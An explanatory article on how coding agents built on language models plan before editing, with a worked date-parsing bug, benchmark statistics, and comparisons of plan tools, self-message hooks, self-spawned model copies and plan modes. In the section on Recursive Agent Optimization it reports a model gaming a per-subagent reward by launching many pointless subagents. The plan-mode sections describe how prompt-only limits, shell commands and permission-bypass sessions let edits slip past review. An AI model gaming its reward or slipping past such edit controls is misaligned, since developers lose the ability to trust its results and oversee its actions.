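# Self-messages and planning before coding in language-model coding agents

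## How coding agents work and what counts as a plan

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work, such as fixing bugs, adding features and rewriting old code. It reads a codebase, edits files and runs tests until it finishes the task or something stops it. Some agents write a plan before they edit any code, and a few send themselves a message asking for one. Others start the task immediately. Researchers have tested whether planning helps, and their results depend heavily on how they define "plan".

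### The agent loop

A language model only takes in text and returns text, so it can't edit a file itself. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of leading coding models, therefore divides the agent into the model and the harness, which is the ordinary code around it. The harness assembles the model's input, runs the operations specified in the model's output, and determines when the next turn starts.

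In an invented example of a small repair job, a library has a function `parse_date` with an option, `dayfirst`, for countries that write the day before the month. With that option on, the function correctly reads `03/04/2025` as 3 April but misreads `03-04-2025` as 4 March. A user reports the bug, and a developer pastes the report into a coding agent.

The harness first sends the model standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of tools such as searching, reading, editing and running tests, and the bug report. The model returns a line of reasoning and a request, known as a tool call, to search the code for `dayfirst`. The harness runs the search and appends the result, known as the observation, which shows that the word occurs in `parser.py`. On the second turn, the model receives all of this and returns a tool call to read that file, where the branch for hyphenated dates ignores the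 `dayfirst` option. It edits the branch on the third turn and runs the tests on the fourth. One test fails because the edit broke the international year-first format, such as `2025-04-03`, which also has hyphens. The model narrows the fix to dates that don't start with a four-digit year and runs the tests again, and they pass. Its next reply is a short summary with no tool call, so the harness stops.

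This cycle of reasoning, action and observation is called the ReAct loop, and the full record of one run is called its trajectory. The loop can be very short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a teaching agent with an 18-line loop and five tools for the model. Ark stops when the model calls a tool named `finish` or when it reaches a turn limit. It used six to eight tool calls on each of its three small bug-fix tasks. Valente found the same basic design in two much larger agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode.

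The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness must resend whatever the model will need. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, and harnesses handle this limit differently. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, describes mini-SWE-agent, which lets the message list grow. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks the length after each tool result and compacts the record once it passes a threshold. Ark resends only the four latest turns, plus a summary of the files read and searches made.

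When Ark resends earlier turns, it includes the tool, its arguments and the observation, but not the line where the model wrote its reasoning. A plan written on that line would therefore be missing from the next call.

### Direct execution and plan-then-act

The date repair above is an example of direct execution, in which the agent receives the task with no separate or required planning step. The agent reasoned as it went but never wrote a plan. In a plan-then-act design, a plan exists before the first edit. For the date bug, the plan might be to reproduce the fault, list every hyphenated format the library accepts, change the branch, add a test for each format, and run the whole suite.

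Listing the formats would have revealed the year-first dates before the edit broke them, but the test suite caught the mistake one turn later, with almost no extra work. The case for planning is stronger where feedback is missing. Ark failed two of ten tasks. In one of them, the model had to rename a function, and it changed the definition and the visible test but missed other places that used the old name. The visible tests passed, so the model saw no sign of the error, and only the hidden evaluation exposed it. A plan that began by listing every use of the name might have prevented this, though the list might have missed the same places.

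### Four things called planning

Many current models produce private reasoning before they answer. On the date bug, a model might use this reasoning to work through the hyphenated formats before its first search. The reasoning happens inside a single model call, and whether any of it reaches the next call depends on the harness. It also may not contain a list of steps to compare with the trajectory later.

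A plan the model writes for itself is different because later calls can read it. It is in the context as ordinary text, or in a task list that the model updates through a plan tool. It is specific to the job and can be wrong about it. If the model writes that only one function handles hyphens when two do, that error becomes part of the input for every later step.

Developers also put workflows in the prompt. Ark's system prompt requires the model to read every file before changing it, a rule Valente added after seeing patches to files the model had never opened. Such a workflow contains a person's general knowledge of how to do repairs, but nothing specific to dates. Sypherd (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, recommends writing the plan by hand when an agent repeatedly faces the same kind of task, on the grounds that language models plan poorly. That judgement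 was about 2024 models, which were far weaker than today's.

A plan can also be a proposal that a person reviews. Many products offer a plan mode, in which the agent may inspect the code but not change it, and proposes a plan. The developer can then object, for example, that the library also accepts year-first dates, which the model may not have noticed.

Results for one of these don't carry over to another, because each changes something different about the run. If reviewed plans raise the share of bugs fixed, some of the gain comes from the reviewer, and an agent working alone won't get it. If a developer's workflow helps, the developer knew a good procedure, but the model might not have written one itself. A written plan could also help a model that has no private reasoning and add nothing to a model that has already worked out the same steps before its first tool call. So a negative result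 for self-written plans on a recent model wouldn't refute an older positive one, and neither would show whether reading the plan is worth a developer's time.

### Where the two approaches come from

The disagreement over planning before acting is older than language models. Classical AI planners took a formal description of the starting state, the possible actions and the goal, and searched for a sequence of actions before anything moved. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone has to translate the problem into symbols, and a few errors can make the whole plan fail. In the 1980s, roboticists such as Rodney Brooks instead built machines that chose each movement from current sensor readings. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two approaches for language models. Besides taking ordinary actions, the model could write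 a "thought", which adds text to the context but changes nothing in the environment. It could use thoughts to make, track and revise a plan. On two interactive benchmarks, a text game and a simulated web shop, this beat systems trained specifically for such tasks by 34 and 10 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed that interleaving thought with action explained the performance, finding that it came from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test problems.

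In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced a popular instruction, "Let's think step by step", with an instruction to devise a plan and then carry it out. On six sets of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's average accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. Adding detailed advice, such as extracting the relevant variables and taking care over calculation, raised it to 76.7%, so most of the gain came with the advice. The model wrote the plan and carried it out in a single reply, with no tools or observations in between. This is a serious difference from a coding agent, which gets new information as it works, like the failed test in the date example that arrived only after the first edit.

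Huang and colleagues describe a trade-off between breaking the task into steps at the start and deciding each step along the way. Steps set at the start stay tied to the original goal, but one wrong step can ruin the rest unless the plan is revised. Deciding along the way lets the model adapt to feedback, but it may drift from the goal over a long trajectory.

### Benchmarks, success and cost

Most of the evidence on coding agents comes from a few benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks drawn from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent is given the issue and the old code, and passes if its change satisfies hidden tests, which check both the fix and behaviour that should stay the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model often failed. The audit found material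 flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes.

SWE-bench Pro is meant to be harder. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects, and some of the problems might take a professional days. OpenAI recommended it as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. By then the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

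Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks, such as compiling software or training a model, and checks the results with tests. Its versions differ a lot. Anthropic's Fable 5 model scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. Version 4.0 dropped eight tasks, fixed 19 and set an eight-hour limit on every task, according to the Terminal-Bench announcement.

Broken tests distort a comparison between planning and direct execution less than they distort the scores, since both agents face the same bad tasks. Memorised solutions distort the comparison more, because a model that remembers the fix has little use for a plan. A benchmark with many memorised fixes could therefore make planning look useless when it isn't.

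The success rate is the share of tasks whose final code passes the tests. Cost per solved task is total spending on all attempts, failures included, divided by the number of tasks solved. If an average attempt costs *c* and the success rate is *p*, it comes to *c*/*p*. Say direct execution costs $0.50 per attempt and solves 40% of 500 tasks: $250 for 200 solutions, or $1.25 each. Planning raises the cost to $0.60 and the success rate to 44%: $300 for 220 solutions, about $1.36 each. The planning agent solves more and is still the worse buy on this measure. With attempts costing 20% more, it would have to solve at least 20% more tasks, a success rate of 48%, to break even. (The measure puts no price on a failure, which a developer who has to clean up after one may reasonably resent.)

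### How much is chance

A success rate measured on a finite set of tasks has sampling error. For a rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 500 tasks and 40% success, that is √(0.4 × 0.6/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs roughly 4.3 points either way. The difference between two such scores, treated as independent, has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so a two-point gain from a planning step could easily be due to chance. These standard errors may be too small, because tasks from the same project can succeed or fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for this clustering.

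Success rates also vary by chance when the tasks stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents built on three models ten times each on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With nothing changed between runs, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero did not remove the variation. At the median level of noise, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36.

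A coding agent can solve different tasks from one run to the next even when its overall score barely changes. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper on an early coding agent, reports six runs of the same unchanged agent on a smaller benchmark, all scoring between 17.3% and 18.7%. Two runs combined solved 23.9% of the tasks on average, which implies that the outcome differed between the two on about 12% of tasks.

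Comparing agents task by task reduces noise because the tasks that both solve or both fail drop out. Suppose planning solves 212 of 500 tasks, direct execution solves 200, and they disagree on 60 (12%), with planning alone solving 36 and direct execution alone solving 24. The standard error of the difference is roughly √60/500, or 1.5 points, which is half the unpaired figure. The gain of 2.4 points still isn't convincing. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise further, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller this way.

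Planning studies are especially vulnerable to this problem because a plan changes the trajectory near its start. Bjarnason and colleagues show that a small early difference can change the outcome. In two runs on a task from Django, a web framework, the model's private reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and patched the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Inserting several paragraphs of plan before the first edit will therefore change which tasks an agent solves, even if the plan is worthless.

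## How an agent sends itself a planning request

A model keeps nothing between calls, so it can plan for later calls only by leaving text that the harness will pick up. In the date-parsing job, a useful text would be "list every hyphenated format the library accepts before changing the branch". Coding agents can pass on this text in at least five ways. The choice affects what the next call includes and whether anything prevents the model from editing `parser.py` too early.

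### Plan text in the same response

The simplest method needs no extra machinery. For example, after reading `parser.py`, the model writes a five-line plan as ordinary text and ends the same reply with a tool call, such as one that runs a test to reproduce the fault. The harness runs the test and appends the whole reply to the conversation, followed by the test output, so the model's next input includes the plan just above the output.

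If the reply contains only a plan, without a tool call, the harness finds nothing to run and stops, so the developer gets a plan instead of a fix. This construction also allows a reply to contain both the plan and an edit. In that case, no observation arrives between them, so the model makes the edit with no more information about the library's date formats than it had when it started planning.

The plan may not last, either. Ark drops it immediately if the model writes it on the reasoning line. Other agents can lose it on long jobs. OpenAI's *unrolling the codex agent loop* warns that hundreds of tool calls could exhaust the context window. If the harness then compacts the conversation, the plan survives only if the summary includes it.

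### A plan tool

A plan tool gives the plan a fixed format. Codex has one called `update_plan`. In OpenAI's published definition, it takes an optional explanation and a list of plan items, each with a step and a status. At most one step can be in progress. For the date bug, the model would call the tool with "reproduce the fault" in progress and four other steps pending, and the developer would see a checklist.

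In a comment in Docs.rs' *plan tool.rs*, a source file from a fork of Codex, a programmer writes that the plan tool's function "doesn't do anything useful". Only its inputs matter, because they give the user's interface a structured plan to display. The harness keeps tool calls in the conversation, so the plan reaches the next model call just as a search for `dayfirst` does. For the model, a plan sent through the tool is therefore close to a plan written as ordinary text.

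The wrapper has some advantages. A reply that contains only a plan no longer ends the job, because the plan is a tool call. Revising the plan also puts a fresh copy near the end of the conversation. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to code editors, requires the agent to send its complete *agent plan* with every update and the editor to replace the old one. When the year-first test fails, the model could add a sixth step, "exclude dates that start with a four-digit year", and the developer would see only the new plan. The old plan may still be in the model's conversation.

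A harness can also add planning instructions outside the tool itself. *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (Vaughan, 2026) lists six places where Codex adds planning guidance when the tool is on, including the instructions for subagents and the prompt that summarises a long conversation. This helps preserve the plan when the conversation is summarised, but a developer who connects an outside planner then has two planning systems guiding one model. Codex made the tool opt-in in August 2026. Neither the tool nor the guidance blocks an edit, so the model can change the branch first and record the plan afterwards.

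### A self-message that restarts the loop

With plan text and plan tools, the agent carries on working after it writes the plan. Alberduris, in *RLM, recursion, or just a pause mechanism for Agents?*, describes a 2026 plugin that lets the agent stop, then start again on a message it wrote to itself. The plugin works with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and has three parts in about fifty lines of code:

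- a shell script, `self-message.sh`, which saves a message in a temporary file;
- a stop hook, which is code that Claude Code runs whenever the agent is about to finish;
- a skill, which is a set of instructions explaining the mechanism to the model.

In the date job, the model might read `parser.py` and then run the script with the message "Before editing, list every hyphenated format in the tests and documentation, and write a plan." It then replies without a tool call, which would normally end the job. The stop hook finds the saved message, keeps the job from ending, and returns the message to the model as input. The loop starts again in the same session, with the whole conversation intact.

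This differs from the "Ralph Wiggum loop", a popular method in which an outer program restarts the agent with the same prompt each time it stops. Each restart begins with an empty context, and only files and version history carry over. With the plugin, the agent decides when to pause and what message to send itself.

Alberduris argues that stopping helps, even when the model could have continued, because of how developers train models. After a tool call, the conversation ends with a request for information, and training has taught the model to carry on once the information arrives. After a final reply, the conversation ends with finished work. The model's next output depends on what comes just before it, so a message that follows a finished turn may prompt a change of approach, while the same words in a tool result would lead only to the next step.

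That is plausible, but the model passes its message to the script as an argument, so the words are already in the conversation before the hook returns them. Returning them adds no facts about dates. Any benefit has to come from the message's position, the harness's label for it, or the extra round of reasoning. The label may be a weakness, because Claude Code delivers the text as hook feedback rather than as a user message, and Alberduris suspects that it therefore carries less weight.

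Alberduris reports no success rates, costs or comparisons. A proper test would send the same planning request as a tool result, as hook feedback after a finished turn and as a user's message, and repeat each version many times. Trying the plugin on a few bugs would reveal very little, because agents vary so much between identical runs.

Alberduris also calls the plugin "more of a toy than a useful tool" for now. With no person to correct the agent, a self-message can worsen drift as easily as correct it. If the model has wrongly decided that only one function handles hyphens, its message repeats the mistake, which then comes back to the model as if it were an instruction. Long sessions increase this risk. Alberduris found that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded, reasoned noticeably worse after roughly 100,000 tokens, and every self-message uses up more of the context. The plugin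 allows 200 consecutive messages by default, which Alberduris estimates at 8 to 12 hours of work and advises against. The plugin never stops the agent from editing code.

### A fresh call to the same model

An agent can also send its planning request to a new copy of the model, which starts with an empty conversation. In Claude Code, the agent can do this with one shell command, `claude -p`, followed by a prompt. Alberduris points out that the command starts a second full instance of Claude Code, which can run the same command again.

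For the date bug, the first agent might ask the second to read `parser.py`, list the hyphenated formats and return a plan. The second agent sees that request and whatever it looks up, but not the bug report unless the first agent copies it into the prompt. Its answer comes back as the output of a shell command, without the pages of code the second agent read. This saves context for the first agent, but the plan alone doesn't show whether the second agent checked the documentation.

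The second agent also has editing tools. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, current versions of Claude Code start such runs in a mode that denies any action needing approval, unless someone has set another mode or approved the action in advance. So by default, the second agent will usually fail if it tries to edit the parser. The first agent's permissions don't change.

In Recursive Language Models, a design by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, the model writes code in a Python session, and that code can call new copies of the model. A long input is stored in a variable, so the model can split it up and give each copy a piece without reading the whole input itself. In the date job, the code could give each copy one test file and ask which date formats the file contains. The harness still runs the main loop and starts the main agent's next call.

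*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes a related system, JAZ, in which the handover contains an explicit plan. When the context window fills up, the model calls a new copy of itself with the original inputs, a reference to the full history, a summary of progress and a list of next steps. In a simulation of student life using GPT-5.4 nano, JAZ scored 73% on tasks that required information from more than 50 tasks earlier, against 39% for a similar agent that could also call copies of itself. That agent's code couldn't access the history, so JAZ's gain probably comes more from better memory than from the list of next steps.

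### Training a model to call itself

Most such systems use a model that was not trained to decide when to delegate. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to make that decision. The agent launches a copy of itself by calling the function `launch_subagent` with a goal. Each copy can launch more copies, which produces a tree of agents all running the same model.

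During training, every agent in the tree gets its own reward:

R = s + λ × (average s of the agents it launched)

Here s is a score from 0 to 1 for success on the agent's own task, and λ sets the size of the delegation bonus. If λ is 0.4, an agent that solves its task after three of its four subagents succeed gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. The average is important because when Gandhi and colleagues instead gave a bonus for each successful subagent, the model launched large numbers of them on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate collapsed. They used the delegation bonus in only one of their three main experiments, because the untrained model already delegated enough in the others.

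The training also compares each agent's reward with the average reward of the top-level agents in other attempts at the same problem, and reinforces behaviour that scores above that average. Because a tree can have far more subagents than top-level agents, Gandhi and colleagues gave each level of the tree equal total weight. On medium-difficulty crafting problems, the full method reached 89% success, compared with 75% without the equal weighting and 79% without separate rewards for subagents.

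The experiments compared recursive agents with single agents on three benchmarks. TextCraft-Synth is a crafting game in which items require other items, Oolong-Real consists of questions about very long game transcripts, and DeepDive requires chains of web searches. The times cover only tasks on which both agents succeeded or, for Oolong-Real, both scored above zero.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Recursive agent | Average time, single and recursive |
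|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TextCraft-Synth, 8K-token context | 24% | 95% | 7.1 s and 9.9 s |
| TextCraft-Synth, 256K-token context | 73% | 96% | 35.7 s and 19.8 s |
| Oolong-Real, average score | 0.203 | 0.320 | 12.6 s and 175.4 s |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 13.3 s and 233.0 s |

Context limits don't fully explain the recursive agent's gains on TextCraft-Synth. With 256K tokens, which was enough for every task, it solved 88% of the hardest problems, while the single agent solved 20%. Delegation saved time on TextCraft-Synth because most subagents could run at once. On DeepDive, each search depended on the one before, and only 1.6% of the delegations ran concurrently.

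The DeepDive result is weaker evidence than its 16-point gain suggests. It comes from 50 tasks, so the gain has a standard error of about 9 points if the two scores are independent. The recursive agent also took 121 steps on tasks that the single agent solved in five, so some of its advantage may come from the extra work.

None of the benchmarks involves editing a codebase. Crafting suits recursion unusually well because making an ingredient is a smaller version of making the final item. A coding task can combine different kinds of work, such as finding date formats, choosing a fix and running tests, and Gandhi and colleagues call such mixed tasks an open problem.

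### Self-programmed execution

O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, goes further and removes the harness's loop. The whole design fits in one line:

self-call(prefix) := eval(complete(prefix))

The model continues the text in `prefix` by writing a program, which the harness then runs. If the program contains another self-call, the cycle repeats with the text passed in that call as the new prefix. In the date job, the first program could read `parser.py`, join its contents to the sentence "list the hyphenated formats, no edits yet", and call the model on the result. The planning request is then a string in the program, and the model has chosen the next call's entire input.

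O'Connor had to create a language, SPELL, to make this practical. Each new program normally begins with the text of the previous one, so running it from the top would repeat every earlier action, such as an edit to the parser. Repeating an old self-call would trap the agent in a loop. SPELL allows only a program's last expression to affect the outside world, and earlier ones become inert text. A developer can also withhold groups of functions. An agent that can read files but not write them or run commands could plan the date fix but not make it.

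SPELL is a dialect of Lisp that no model had trained on. O'Connor first tested six models on 32 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 31 from SWE-bench Lite, after dropping a 32nd SWE-bench Lite task because its software environment wouldn't build. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 16 of the SWE-bench Lite tasks. The samples are too small to rank the models, since each score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, but the results show that a model can learn the language from its prompt. On all 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort solved 171 with SPELL and 172 with Codex CLI, and SPELL used about a third as many tokens as Codex CLI.

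GPT-5.4 usually wrote one self-call per step, which recreates the ordinary agent loop. It used SPELL mainly to drop old tool results and combine tool calls. It rarely delegated. O'Connor found two attempts, both probably harmful, and telling the agent to try delegation didn't help.

SPELL includes a short command that an agent can run to display a reminder to research, plan, implement and verify. No agent used it in 1,125 recorded runs. When O'Connor put the reminder into the first program instead, GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved eight of 80 Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed without the reminder, but failed four that it had solved, and the cost rose by 6%. A split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time if the reminder had no effect. At low effort, the number of solved tasks didn't change and the cost rose by 56%.

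O'Connor tested whether models could delegate when a task required it by having them organise three games: a sealed-bid auction, a game of telephone and twenty questions. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 19 of 24 trials when it called copies of itself and waited for each answer. In a harder version, where the copies ran at the same time and exchanged messages, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 22 of 24.

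That comparison has some flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol did the scoring, and the time limit that cut off eight of GPT-5.4's trials did not work in half of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But even if all eight had succeeded, GPT-5.4 would have reached only 16. Newer models seem much better at sending messages between copies of themselves, though the unused reminder suggests they might not choose to do it on a bug like the date error.

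### Plan mode

Plan mode usually adds a human review of the plan before the agent edits any code. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, inspected Claude Code's version in December 2025 and found its implementation surprisingly simple.

When the agent enters plan mode, the harness adds a prompt that forbids changes to anything except a plan file. The prompt also sets out four phases: understand the request, design a solution, review it, and write the final plan. As the agent works, it receives repeated reminders that it is in read-only mode. The plan is a plain Markdown file, and the model appears to write it with its ordinary file-editing tool. When the model calls the tool for leaving plan mode, the harness reads the file from disk and shows it to the developer.

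Ronacher had expected the harness to make the tools read-only, but the editing tools were still available, and only the prompt discouraged their use. The agent could also enter plan mode itself by calling a tool. In that case the agent does send itself a planning request, but it chooses only when to send it, because Anthropic wrote the text.

Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes firmer limits. Claude Code now blocks source edits until the developer approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the developer has made it possible to bypass permissions. Ronacher normally gives the agent every permission, so this exception may explain part of the difference. Anthropic may also have tightened the mode since his account.

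Blocking the editing tool doesn't prevent all edits during planning, because a shell command can also rewrite `parser.py`. Where Claude Code's automatic mode is available, a second model reviews shell commands during planning by default. Otherwise, commands outside a read-only set need the developer's approval. Sessions that can bypass permissions skip both checks. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes instructions as advisory and permission rules as enforced controls. A blocked tool call fails even if the model overlooks a reminder.

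When approving a plan, the developer can let the agent proceed with automatic review of its actions or require approval for each edit. The next model call normally includes the plan and the exploration that led to it, but an optional setting lets the developer clear the exploration when accepting the plan. A plan for the date bug that ended "handle all the formats found above" would then be useless, because the next call wouldn't include those formats.

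OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* documents a `/plan` command that switches the conversation into plan mode and uses any text typed after it as the first planning request. Developers can't run the command during a task, but they can queue it for later. The prompt in OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)* asks for a plan detailed enough to hand to someone else. According to a user's post, *Adjusting Codex plan mode*, Codex kept the plan in the context window and not in a file, so a request for one small change made the model rewrite the whole plan. In January, OpenAI (2026) changed the code because the interface treated any final message in plan mode as the plan and could ask the developer for approval too soon.

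In the plan mode of Cursor, another coding tool, the agent asks questions, studies the code and writes a plan that the developer can edit as a Markdown file. Work starts when the developer clicks to build. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, Cursor suggests this mode when a prompt contains words associated with complex tasks. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026 but kept its harness.

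Editing a plan file only helps if the model reads the edited version. In *Models ignore manual plan edits*, a Cursor user reported correcting some file paths in a plan, but the agents kept using the old ones. The old plan may still have been in the conversation, though the report doesn't establish the cause. A developer who adds "check year-first dates" to the plan for the date bug could have the same problem and wouldn't be able to tell from the file on disk.

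Google's Gemini CLI limits the tools themselves in plan mode. According to *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026), the agent can search and read the codebase but can't modify it. Products with a "plan mode" therefore differ in whether an early edit is against the instructions or impossible, which is the difference that matters most here.

The table sets out the five constructions as they would work on the date bug.

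| Construction | What the model writes | Where the text is stored | What the next call sees | What stops an early edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan text | A free-form plan in an ordinary reply | The conversation | The plan, until the harness drops or summarises it | Nothing |
| Plan tool | A list of steps with statuses | A tool call in the conversation, shown to the developer as a checklist | The latest list, often with older versions | Nothing |
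| Self-message | A planning request, a plan or a note | A temporary file, then the conversation | The whole conversation, with the message repeated as hook feedback | Nothing |
| Fresh call | A prompt for a new copy of the model | The new copy's input | The new copy sees the prompt and what it looks up; the first agent sees its answer | Limits on the new copy's tools, where they exist; nothing extra for the first agent |
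| Plan mode | A plan for the developer to approve | A file in Claude Code and Cursor; the conversation in Codex | The plan, usually with the exploration behind it | Reminders, blocked edits or missing tools, depending on the product |

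## What a written plan changes in the code that follows

In all five constructions, text that a model wrote becomes part of the input for the code it writes next. For the date bug, the next call might contain the sentence "year-first dates also use hyphens" alongside the bug report. Most of the evidence on how such a sentence affects the code comes from short programs that a model writes in one reply, with no codebase or tools. These tests leave out much of a coding agent's work, but researchers can change the plan while keeping everything else the same.

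### Why a model's own text changes its code

A language model produces one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write this as P(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁) in *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*. The formula is the same whether a person or the model wrote the earlier tokens. A line in the plan about year-first dates therefore makes code that handles them more likely, much as the same line in the bug report would.

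Some models solve fewer coding problems when they can't write comments. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) told 14 models to leave all comments out of their programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style problems, GPT-5.4 Nano's success rate fell from 59.6% to 46.1%, and a small Gemma model's fell from 53.7% to 39.2%. Ten of the 14 showed no significant change, so models differ a lot in how much they depend on comments.

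A plan also adds computation, because the model does a full round of calculation for every token it writes. In principle that could help even if the words were useless. Pan and colleagues tested this by placing text at the top of a weaker model's program before it wrote any code. Random text as long as a useful comment lowered the success rate by 17.9 percentage points on average, and sensible comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8. Extra tokens clearly aren't enough. (Tokens that the model produces itself might still help in this way, since they can hold intermediate results.)

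Writing a plan also settles the approach before coding starts. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small Qwen model had to schedule tasks, always running the shortest waiting task next. The model planned to put every task in a queue sorted by length and run them in order. When the same problem description had irregular capital letters, it planned instead to track the current time and choose among the tasks that had arrived. The code followed the plan both times. The first plan ignores arrival times, so it fails when a short task arrives late. The second plan is better, but its code, as listed in the paper, never removes a finished task and would run forever.

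This is only one pair of outputs, and the model might have switched plans without the capital letters. Still, it shows that a lot can depend on a few early lines and that a better plan doesn't guarantee better code.

### How good a plan has to be

If the model writes a plan first, its chance of producing a particular program is a sum over all the plans it might write:

p(code | task) = Σ p(plan | task) × p(code | task, plan)

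The first factor on the right is the chance that the model writes that plan, and the second is the chance that it writes that code once the plan is in its input. An agent usually samples one plan and keeps it.

To see when this beats direct execution, call a plan sound if correct code that follows it would solve the task. Let *q* be the chance that the plan is sound, *a* the chance of success after a sound plan, and *b* the chance after a bad one, which the model may ignore or correct as it writes. Planning then succeeds with probability *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. If direct execution succeeds with probability *d*, and *a* is greater than *b*, planning wins when

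*q* > (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*)

In an invented example, an agent succeeds 60% of the time with a sound plan (*a* = 0.6), 10% with an unsound plan (*b* = 0.1) and 40% with no plan (*d* = 0.4). Planning then helps only if more than 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the plans are sound. If 70% are sound, the agent succeeds 45% of the time when it plans. If 50% are sound, it succeeds 35% of the time, which is worse than not planning.

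The threshold rises with *d*. If direct execution succeeded 55% of the time in the same example, 90% of the plans would have to be sound. A stronger model probably writes better plans too, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether planning becomes more or less useful as models improve. That depends on whether the threshold or the share of sound plans rises faster.

### Self-planning

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, ran an early test using two calls to the same model. In the first call, the model received eight example problems with short, handwritten plans, followed by the new problem, and returned a numbered plan. In the second, it received the problem and the plan, and returned code. The main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, and the main benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from which they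 removed the eight used as examples.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval with extra tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct, no examples | 48.1% | 37.2% |
| Examples of problems and code, no plan | 52.6% | 44.2% |
| Self-planning | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| Plan derived from the reference solution | 74.4% | 57.7% |

Self-planning beat direct generation by 12.2 points on the original tests, but the direct prompt contained no examples. Against a prompt with examples of code, the gain was 7.7 points. With the extra tests, that gain fell to 2.0 points, or three problems out of 156. Part of the original gain therefore came from the examples, and some of the additional programs that passed the original tests were not fully correct.

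Swapping the planner gives better evidence that the content of the plan matters. A smaller model, code-cushman-001, solved 34.0% of the problems directly, 30.1% with its own plans, and 44.9% with plans from code-davinci-002. The same model wrote the code each time, so its own plans seem to have been poor enough to lower its score, while the larger model's plans were good enough to raise it.

Planning also helped more on harder problems. The gain over direct generation was 6 points on the easiest of three groups and 19 points on each of the other two. The problems were still short functions, and "hard" here means hard for a model from 2022.

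Jiang and colleagues also gave each method several attempts per problem, keeping the plan fixed and varying only the code. With ten attempts, self-planning solved 76.3% of the problems at least once and direct generation solved 75.0%, so the gap had nearly closed. The plan mostly made the model more likely to succeed on the first try at problems it could eventually solve without a plan.

### PlanSearch

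PlanSearch (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024, *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*) varies the plan instead. Wang and colleagues suspected that repeated attempts failed because models kept producing the same wrong idea with small changes to the code. They ran two experiments on LiveCodeBench to check whether the idea was the bottleneck.

In the first experiment, researchers collected programs that had passed the tests, asked a model to describe each one in ordinary language, and gave the description to GPT-4o-mini along with the problem. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose substantially, even with descriptions of only ten tokens, and longer descriptions helped more. The model could often write the program once it had the right idea. However, the descriptions came from working code, so they contained information that a model planning for itself wouldn't have.

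In the second, GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution sketches for each of 75 problems that it solved sometimes but not always, and then 25 programs for each sketch. Once the sketch was fixed, success rates moved towards 0% or 100%. A problem with a success rate near 50% often had some sketches that nearly always worked and others that nearly never did. In the break-even formula, *a* was close to 1 and *b* close to 0 for many of these problems.

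PlanSearch uses this by generating many different sketches:

1. The model writes several observations about the problem, typically three to six.
2. It receives the observations singly and in pairs, and derives new observations from them.
3. For each resulting combination, it writes a solution in ordinary language. It then writes a second solution on the assumption that the first is wrong.
4. It turns each solution into pseudocode and then into Python.

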